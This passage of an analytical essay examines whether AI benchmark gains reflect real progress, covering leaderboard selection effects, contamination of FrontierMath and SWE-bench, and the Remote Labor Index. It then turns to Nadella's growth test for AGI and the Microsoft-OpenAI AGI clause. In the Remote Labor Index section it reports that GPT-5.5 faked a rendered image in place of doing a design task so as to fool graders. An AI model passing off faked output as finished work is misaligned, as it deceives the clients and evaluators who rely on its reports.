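Singh and colleagues argued that private testing inflates ratings through the selection shown in the table above, and they ran a simulation to estimate by how much. Their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had simply chosen how much the simulated versions varied, and that this choice determined the result. This is a good objection. LMArena estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would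 shrink to zero as new votes arrived. The table's method gives about the same 11-point gain if the random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but it does not rebut the researchers' argument, because a developer that publishes only its best result exploits that noise. Two copies are too few to show how much a developer usually gains this way.

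The researchers then submitted two versions of a larger model, which got 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may reflect a real preference among users for one version. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to find their best model this way. Whether it is right depends on how closely users' preferences match the abilities that buyers care about, and for Llama 4 the match seems to have been poor. Luck worth 10 or 20 points is unlikely to explain a fall from second place to 32nd, so the tuning probably mattered much more than the selection. Private testing may still have helped, because a developer that tries 27 styles can find out which one voters like.

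The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2 percent, and argued that this data was valuable for training. When they raised the data's share of one model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so the result did not apply to the leaderboard. It also denied favouring large developers and said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that this had not been clear to everyone, and agreed to label some ratings provisional until 2,000 new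 votes had come in.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper by AI sceptics, draws on this research to argue that such leaderboards measure how well answers persuade typical users. This is a fair criticism of leaderboards based on popular votes, but many tests do not use them.

### FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. Epoch AI, the research organisation that had introduced the test a month earlier, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it only around the time of the o3 announcement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, said that many of the people writing the problems had not known about the funding. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according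 to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed the main complaints and added that OpenAI, besides funding the benchmark, had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. As a further safeguard, Epoch AI was still preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly, but would have let it tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

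None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld problems. The critics were therefore right that outsiders had to take the score on trust.

The evidence of contamination is firmer for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task gives the model a description of a real bug in a public software project, along with the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

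OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in up to 15 exchanges per task. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

At OpenAI's request, experienced engineers also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs for not using a name that the task description never mentioned. Remembering the software helps a model greatly with tests like these. One hidden test required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's published history.

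Together, the two problems make the highest scores hard to interpret. The flawed tasks OpenAI identified make up about 16 percent of the whole test, so a model with no memory of the answers would struggle to score much above 84 percent, and the best score had reached 80.9 percent. OpenAI did not work out how much of that score came from memory, so its audit does not show that earlier gains were fake. OpenAI's conclusion has outside support, since Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

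OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass. A model might also have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state. But most overly strict tests lower scores, so a flawed benchmark can understate a model's ability as well as exaggerate it.

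### Testing AI on paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of these problems. It uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include architectural drawings, video, audio, product design and data analysis. They took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each (median 11.5) and cost about $144,000 in total.

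An AI agent receives the client's instructions and any files the freelancer had, and produces a finished piece of work. Three judges compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the original study, the judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time.

The best agent in that study, Manus, passed only about six projects. Other agents delivered corrupted files, unfinished work or videos that were far too short, such as eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The best score has since risen very quickly.

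| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, and none of those projects' descriptions appear in web searches. Finished work for a few projects is partly online, so the researchers block the relevant sites.

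Selective reporting could raise the score a little. With about 240 projects, a score near 41 percent has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. By the same arithmetic as before, choosing the best of 27 identical runs might add 6 points. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 21.3 percent for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2 leads them by about 20 points.

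A more serious worry is that a model can please the graders without doing the work well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom as a 3D model and produce realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, which would have fooled a judge who looked only at the picture. The Center developed the index with the data company Scale AI. When it tried using an AI judge, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human judges.

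The index therefore relies on human judges, who can open the files and check them but can also make mistakes. Judges in the original study had at most 20 minutes per project, and *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that it is unclear what stops judges from being swayed by superficial qualities. Mazeika and colleagues did recheck every AI deliverable that the judges had passed. Some errors probably remain, but they would have to be very common to explain a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent.

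Part of the rise came from giving agents more time, money and tools. In the first tests, agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software, Brand and Burnham report. The budget was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise the work before delivery. It set the budget at $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The early scores therefore probably understated what the models could do, so the later increase overstates how much the models themselves improved.

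The models still improved a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent, even with more software and a much longer time limit. Anthropic's table also lists 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, the model immediately before the one that scored 41.3 percent.

A developer could prepare for the index by buying thousands of similar freelance projects and training a model on them. The model's score would then overstate how well it does unrelated work. But learning to produce floor plans and advertisements that clients would accept is useful, whereas memorising the repairs in SWE-bench Verified is of little use outside the test.

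### Problems with no answer to leak

Open mathematical problems provide a different kind of evidence, because a model has no existing proof to memorise. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, is one such problem and remains unproven. A model's training data contains many earlier theorems and partial attempts, and a new proof may depend heavily on them, but human mathematicians use earlier work too.

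Repeated attempts undermine a leaderboard rating but not a proof. If a developer publishes the best of 27 ratings, that rating partly reflects luck, whereas a valid proof is just as valid if an AI finds it after a thousand failures. Style doesn't help much either, particularly when a proof is in a formal language, because a computer can then check that every step follows from the ones before. People still need to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem they wanted to solve.

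Companies can still choose which results to announce. If they publicise only successes, outsiders cannot work out how often AI solves problems of a given difficulty, or what each solution cost. Proofs show what AI can do at its best, so they are poor evidence of how reliable it is in ordinary use.

### What gaming can still explain

Anyone choosing between two models a few points apart on a public test should still suspect that memorization, luck or style explains the gap. The Llama 4 affair, OpenAI's audits and the FrontierMath dispute justify that suspicion, even without proof that OpenAI misused the FrontierMath answers. A high score also becomes less informative once developers have competed over the same public questions for a year or two.

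In early 2025, much of the evidence for AI progress came from tests like these, so it was easier to extend this suspicion to AI progress as a whole. By late 2026, a sceptic also has to explain why human judges accept so much more freelance work done by AI, and how AI contributes to proofs that nobody had written before. Gaming is a poor explanation for either. An executive who still dismisses AGI claims therefore needs another argument, such as that these abilities are too narrow, too unreliable or too slow to change the economy.

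Some of those arguments remain plausible. The index leaves out work that requires dealing with a client or being part of a team, and its projects come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if AI scored very high, people would delegate more tasks to it and check the results, but whole jobs would not disappear. The abilities of AI agents are also uneven. The Center for AI Safety found that they could finish some long design and coding jobs in minutes but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

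*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Whether that rules them out as AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

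## Judging AI by economic growth: Nadella's 10 percent test

In February 2025, Satya Nadella dismissed claims of AGI as "benchmark hacking" and proposed judging AI by whether economies grow much faster, with 10 percent a year as his main figure. AI agents can now complete many real freelance projects, but the US economy is still growing at about its usual pace.

Economic growth is a sensible way to judge whether AI has made people richer, but a poor way to find out whether AGI exists. Years of 10 percent growth would be strong evidence of something close to AGI, but slow growth is much weaker evidence against it, because a very capable system could exist for years before it affected the statistics.

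### Three figures and no deadline

Nadella told Patel that if AI was like the Industrial Revolution, it should bring the same kind of growth: "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%". A few sentences later he settled on "the world growing at 10%". He probably meant 10 percent, or perhaps 7, for the whole world, and 5 percent after inflation for rich countries.

Nadella did not specify whether the 10 percent was before or after inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, an economy that grows by 10 percent before inflation produces only about 7 percent more. He also misstated the starting point, saying that the developed world was growing at 2 percent, or zero after inflation. Economists normally quote that 2 percent after subtracting inflation, so he subtracted it twice. Rich countries would have to go from 2 percent to 5, which is a big jump but smaller than one from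 zero.

The Industrial Revolution did not bring 10 percent growth either. It made the world economy grow about ten times faster, but the starting rate was very low. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the highest long-run growth rate on record at around 3 percent a year.

Nadella was still using the test in June 2026, at a live recording of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. He said that if companies praised their models while the economy grew at 2 percent, "this is not going to end well", according to the transcript in *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026). The summary published with the transcript lists 10 percent growth as his benchmark for AGI. It adds the condition that an extra token (a small chunk of text that models process and providers charge for) has to be worth what it costs. IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉：AGI并非终点，无脑烧钱撑不起AI未来*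 (2026), a Chinese report on the event, paraphrased him as saying that many companies were using AI to follow a trend rather than to create value.

Judging by the American record, electricity would have failed Nadella's test, though he told the Hard Fork audience that it had brought the kind of broad acceleration he wanted from AI. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summarises an essay in that journal by Charles Jones of Stanford University. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car, antibiotics, computers and the internet. None of these technologies raised the long-run rate, though growth might well have slowed without them.

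### What 10 percent growth would take

Small differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in size.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| 7% | 10 | 2.0 times | 5.4 times |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 times | 10.8 times |

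Patel pointed out that 10 percent growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would add $10 trillion in the first year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), so about $3 trillion of that would have come anyway. After ten years, annual output would be $259 trillion at 10 percent growth, compared with $134 trillion at 3 percent.

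Economists divide growth into three sources: more labour, more capital (such as machines and buildings), and total factor productivity, which is the output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. About two-thirds of income goes to labour. If capital grows as fast as output, a standard approximation is:

growth = 1.5 × total factor productivity growth + labour growth

If human labour grows by 1 percent a year, ordinary growth of 3 percent requires total factor productivity to rise by about 1.3 percent a year, while 10 percent growth requires 6 percent.

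AI could also add to the labour supply. If productivity kept rising by 1.3 percent, 10 percent growth would require labour to grow by 8 percent a year. The human workforce cannot grow that fast, but AI systems that do people's work might make up the difference. After nine years at that rate, total labour would have doubled, and AI would be doing almost as much work as all the people in the economy.

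Forecasters who expect AI to add little to growth mostly treat it as a way to make existing tasks cheaper, while those who expect very high growth treat it as a new supply of workers.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known low estimate in a paper that year called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the amount it would save on them:

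1. AI could do or speed up tasks that make up about 20 percent of the US economy.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. That comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27 percent, the average from two studies, one of professional writing and one of customer support. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is roughly 15 percent.
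4. Saving 15 percent on 4.6 percent of tasks raises total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent.

That is the total for ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger, because companies invest more when their equipment becomes more productive. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

The multiplication is sound, but its inputs are old. The customer support study covered an assistant that a company introduced mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and the writing study tested ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022. These tools could suggest a reply or help to draft a letter, but they could not carry out a long project alone. The 23 percent came from research on computer vision, a different kind of AI from the language models that companies now use most. Other economists have put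 in different numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

Even very generous assumptions give a result far below Nadella's 10 percent target. If AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 30 percent, productivity would rise by 15 percent over ten years, or about 1.4 percent a year. World growth might then reach 4 or 5 percent a year.

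The method limits the answer because it counts only savings on work that people already do, leaving out new products, faster scientific research and the possibility that AI systems become additional workers. Official bodies have mostly produced estimates of a similar size. Cunningham (2025) compiled a table of forecasts that lists a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points from researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 0.29 points from the European Central Bank, and 30 points from Epoch AI.

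### How AI workers could make growth explode

Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their paper while at Epoch AI. They define explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year and describe three ways AI that can replace human workers might cause it.

The most far-reaching is a feedback loop. Companies can use their profits to buy more machines, but a country's workforce normally can't grow as quickly. If AI can do people's jobs, investment can expand the workforce too. Some of the new workers do research, which makes all the others more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent, based on past data on how much harder new ideas have become to find. If twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much at the same productivity, doubling them along with research effort eventually multiplies output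 by 2.5. The extra output can fund an even larger expansion, so growth keeps speeding up.

Growth could also explode without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu start with an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second. At 2023 chip prices, running an AI with that much computing power would cost about $15,000 a year. In their model, growth passes 30 percent if society invests at least a fifth of its income, which many countries already do. But the result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, an AI worker costs $150,000 a year, and society would have to invest its entire income. Falling chip prices would lower the cost, though the robots needed for physical work would add to it.

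The third possibility is a one-off jump in output. Suppose AI does 90 percent of tasks almost for free and people do the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, with moderately strong bottlenecks, output would eventually rise a hundredfold. Annual growth would also depend on how quickly AI was adopted. It would average 58 percent if the rise took ten years, and 10 percent, Nadella's target, if it took 48 years.

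Erdil and Besiroglu considered several objections, including regulation, which they thought unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They argued that governments would find it hard to give up such large economic and military advantages, and that enforcing a ban would require monitoring more and more people as AI became cheaper to develop. They still put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

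Epoch AI later built the feedback loop into a simulation called GATE. Investment pays for more chips and better software, which let AI do more tasks. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the simulation can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They then assumed, more conservatively, that displaced workers never find other tasks, that investors are unsure how far automation will go, and that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. Growth still reached 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

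These figures are not forecasts. GATE's standard settings produced growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. The model also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho took this as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI, but acknowledged that investors might see obstacles that the model leaves out.

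*GATE* (2025), the model's technical paper, says that the model does not distinguish mental from physical tasks, so in the simulation software alone can eventually do everything, including jobs that would need a robot. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and legal limits on automating jobs such as a judge's. Some of its other omissions would speed growth up, such as advances in technologies other than AI. But it does not explicitly account for how long companies take to adopt new technology, which is a serious omission when the question is how soon growth will accelerate.

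### Weak links

Economists who expect a slower effect point out that most production requires many different tasks, and the ones AI cannot do, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. In the 1986 Challenger disaster, a rubber seal stiffened by the cold destroyed a space shuttle, no matter how well its other parts worked. Similarly, a drug company with an AI that designs a thousand promising medicines a day still has to test them on patients.

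Jones and Tonetti measure the problem with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It describes how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so an unlimited supply of some tasks still produces a limited amount of output. If AI provides an unlimited supply of tasks that currently make up a share s of GDP, output increases by this factor:

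(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider an AI that does all the work anyone could do remotely on a computer, work they value at a third of GDP. Many people would call such a system AGI, but with σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, the formula gives a gain of only about 19 percent.

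The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. GATE's standard setting is equivalent to about 0.61, which would give a gain of 87 percent. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is low compared with the studies that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, which estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. But those studies measure how easily machines replace workers in general, not how easily one task substitutes for another, so they do not establish whether 0.3 is too low.

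The formula also assumes that the people AI replaces do nothing else useful. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the inputs already there, output would rise by another 50 percent, and the total gain would be almost 80 percent instead of 19. Not every accountant can become an electrician, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. Whether knowledge workers move on to new work, as Nadella hopes, therefore affects growth as well as wages.

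Jones and Tonetti then simulate how automation might spread over time. Better machines lead to more ideas, which lead to better machines, but tasks that still need people slow the process down. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and almost reaches 10 percent in 2040. The fast version already looks too fast, because it starts at 4.2 percent, more than the US economy grew in 2025. The slow version's weakness is that it relies on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step Jones and Tonetti describe as "heroic".

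| Scenario | σ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes 4.6% of tasks cheaper over ten years | Not used | About 0.07% more productivity a year |
| Machines improve at their historical pace | 0.3 | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| All machines improve as fast as computers have | 0.3 | Almost 10% growth by 2040 |
| GATE with extra obstacles, 40% of tasks automated | 0.61 | 12% growth |
| GATE with standard settings, 30% of tasks automated | 0.61 | More than 20% growth |

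*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the two camps disagree largely about how much weak links constrain growth. History supports the economists as long as automation is partial. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. But no past technology could do nearly every task, so history is a poor guide to what would happen if AI removed the last weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth eventually explodes if that happens. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how soon AI will be able to do the hardest remaining tasks, many of them physical, and whether laws and customs will allow it.

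Many economists doubt that even very advanced AI would bring close to 10 percent growth. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists about a scenario for 2030 in which AI performs at the level of highly competent chief executives and robots can do every task in a factory. On average, they gave it a 14 percent chance. If the scenario came true, the median economist predicted, the US would grow 3.5 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent in their overall forecast. That would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050, but it would fall short of even Nadella's 5 percent for rich countries.

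Investors may be more optimistic. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper that estimates how much growth would justify the AI industry's spending. The paper's model implies that average growth would rise from 2 percent to 7 percent. However, the model assumes that nothing impedes investment, so it probably overstates how closely spending is linked to expected growth.

### US growth in 2026

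The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). It grew by about 1.1 percent over those three months, which would add up to 4.3 percent if it kept the same pace for a year. This was a strong quarter, since the average annual rate since 1947 is 3.1 percent, but single quarters vary widely. The rate was 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second, and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

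The government also revises its GDP figures. Its first estimate for the same quarter, in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), was 3.4 percent. The revision of 0.9 percentage points was larger than AI's entire annual effect in most of the cautious forecasts. If those forecasts are right, nobody will be able to find AI's contribution in a single quarter's GDP.

AI clearly contributed to growth in 2026, but the most visible part came from building and equipping data centres. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the first estimate, the fastest since 2020, and that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4 percent. Investment in software rose by 9.6 percent. Housing investment fell by 3.3 percent, which Rainey attributes partly to competition from data centres,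 while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates.

The main GDP categories do not separate data centres from other investment, so any estimate of their share is rough. Business investment makes up about a seventh of the US economy, so its 12.7 percent growth would have added a little under 2 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. Data centres account for only part of that. Consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of the economy and grew by 3.8 percent, so it added about 2.5 points.

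Imports reduce AI's contribution to GDP considerably. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on chips from Taiwan. The whole $100 million counts as American investment, but statisticians subtract the $60 million because the chips were not made in the US, so GDP rises by only $40 million. The economist James Hamilton made this point about the third quarter in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). He called the net contribution of AI investment "more modest" than the spending suggests. He also found that the biggest change from the previous quarter came from inventories, the goods that companies had produced but not yet sold.

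Nadella would not count a construction boom as success. He told Patel that the growth "can't just be supply-side", and that the winners should be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies that sell it. But GDP includes a data centre as soon as someone builds it, so a large enough building boom could raise growth for several years even if the data centres later sat empty.

Productivity would be better evidence that businesses were benefiting from AI. According to the MIT article, US productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947. If the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, Nadella's 10 percent target would require output per worker to grow by about 9 percent.

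### Does 10 percent growth require AGI?

In the first interview, Patel objected that Nadella's 10 percent growth would require something like AGI, because AI would have to do or support so much human work.

The arithmetic mostly supports Patel. In Jones and Tonetti's example, an AI that did all remote computer work for free would add 19 percent to output, which is less than two years of growth at 10 percent. Even if every displaced worker found an equally productive job, the gain would equal only about six years of such growth. To keep growth at 10 percent for decades, AI would probably have to take over physical work and scientific research too. A system that could do all this would meet most definitions of AGI. Rich countries might reach their lower target of 5 percent for a while with AI that still needed a lot of human help.

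Nadella gave his most relevant reply nine months later, in his second interview with Patel, while discussing which companies would profit from AI. He argued that economic growth has to wait for diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Growth took about 70 years to appear in the Industrial Revolution, he said, and might take 20 or 25 with AI.

Diffusion explains why AGI might not lead to fast growth right away, but that is compatible with Patel's argument that fast growth would not happen without AGI. The delay also weakens Nadella's original argument from February 2025, when he used slow growth to cast doubt on talk of AGI. If AGI takes 20 years to speed up growth, the economy of 2025 would have looked much the same with or without it.

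AI could spread faster than steam engines did. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that developers can train a system once and then run copies of it in many workplaces, which is impossible with people. A sufficiently capable AI might also help companies reorganise, but it could not by itself change licensing laws or persuade patients to trust a machine.

### The strengths and blind spots of a growth test

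No AI company controls the result of Nadella's test, and this is its best feature. A developer can train a model on leaked benchmark answers or publish only its best scores, but neither will make the world economy grow by 10 percent. Government statisticians publish their figures and methods, and they have no particular reason to favour OpenAI or Microsoft. The test also draws attention to whether AI is useful outside the technology industry, which a high score on a maths exam does not show.

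Fast growth in a single country can have other causes, though. Some East Asian economies grew by more than 10 percent a year in the twentieth century by catching up with richer ones, and any country can grow fast for a year after a deep recession. Applying the test to the whole world mostly avoids the problem of catch-up growth. To exclude recoveries, Erdil and Besiroglu compare output with its previous peak, not with the year before. Nadella set no such rule and did not specify how long the growth had to last.

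The test also combines what AI can do with how much companies use it, and these can change separately. If growth stayed at 3 percent, the reason might be weak AI, but it might equally be cautious hospitals, a shortage of electricity or regulators who had withheld approval. Investors mostly need to know the combined result, but a government deciding how to prepare for AGI needs to know which explanation is correct, which requires testing the systems directly.

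GDP also misses some of what makes a technology valuable. Suppose a small company stops paying a translator $1,000 a month and uses a $20 AI service instead. Measured spending on translation falls by $980 a month, even if the translations are just as good. GDP may recover when the company spends its savings. Statisticians also try to adjust for falling prices, but they have trouble valuing services that are free or new. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's greatest benefit could be extra decades of healthy life, most of which would not appear in GDP.

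The most serious problem with the test is that dangerous abilities could appear long before fast growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. AI has to improve nearly every link to make an economy much richer, but an attacker only has to break one. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. This could happen without widespread adoption or a single year of 10 percent growth. A government that waited for Nadella's test to be met before taking AGI seriously would probably act too late.

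A slow test had an advantage for Microsoft, however. When Nadella proposed it, the company still stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. If everyone had accepted 10 percent growth as the standard, AGI's arrival would have been many years away.

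## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements, 2019 to 2026

For several years, Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI contained terms, usually called the AGI clause, that would change the two companies' commercial rights once OpenAI reached AGI. When Satya Nadella dismissed AGI claims in February 2025, OpenAI's board could probably have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. The companies removed most of that risk in October 2025 and nearly all the other terms that depended on AGI in April 2026.

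Nadella therefore had a commercial motive for scepticism. The dates fit that motive fairly well, but they fit other explanations too.

The companies announced some of the terms, and reporters learned of others from leaked documents and unnamed sources. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, made more contract terms public, along with emails and testimony. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping. None of the claims that a judge allowed to proceed in January 2026 required a jury to decide what counts as AGI. Nadella testified in Oakland, California, that May. After the jury's decision, OpenAI's trial lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that the jury had understood how much capital the AI industry needs, which is also why OpenAI gave Microsoft such extensive rights.

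### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would pay for computing power by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. This wording implied that the licence would stop at AGI, but the company did not spell out what would happen after that.

The announcement of OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft also described AGI differently from OpenAI's Charter. The Charter's definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The announcement described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A system that outperformed ordinary workers in most jobs might meet the Charter's definition without matching the world's best physicists.

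In an earlier version of the web page about its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI wrote, "The board determines when we've attained AGI." This was the board of the non-profit, which controlled the for-profit company Microsoft had invested in. OpenAI also stated on the page that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms excluded AGI.

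The clause was meant to prevent anyone from exploiting or abusing AGI commercially, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*. OpenAI had also capped its investors' profits for a similar reason. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and then parting ways with them.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. OpenAI's wording excluded the AGI system itself, which suggests Microsoft could have kept selling older models. Willison describes the clause more broadly, as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The difference would probably have mattered less over time, because few customers would have kept paying for older models if OpenAI was selling AGI elsewhere.

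In 2019 Microsoft had little to lose. It received an exclusive licence to commercialise a single OpenAI model for one year, according to the court's summary of the contracts in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from its use of Azure. In an email that GeekWire found among the court documents, she wrote that the profit cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

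### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion test

In January 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in return for broader rights. Almost two years later, the news site The Information reported that this agreement contained a financial test for AGI. According to the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion. This reported standard, often called "sufficient AGI", comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors. Neither company included it in its public announcements.

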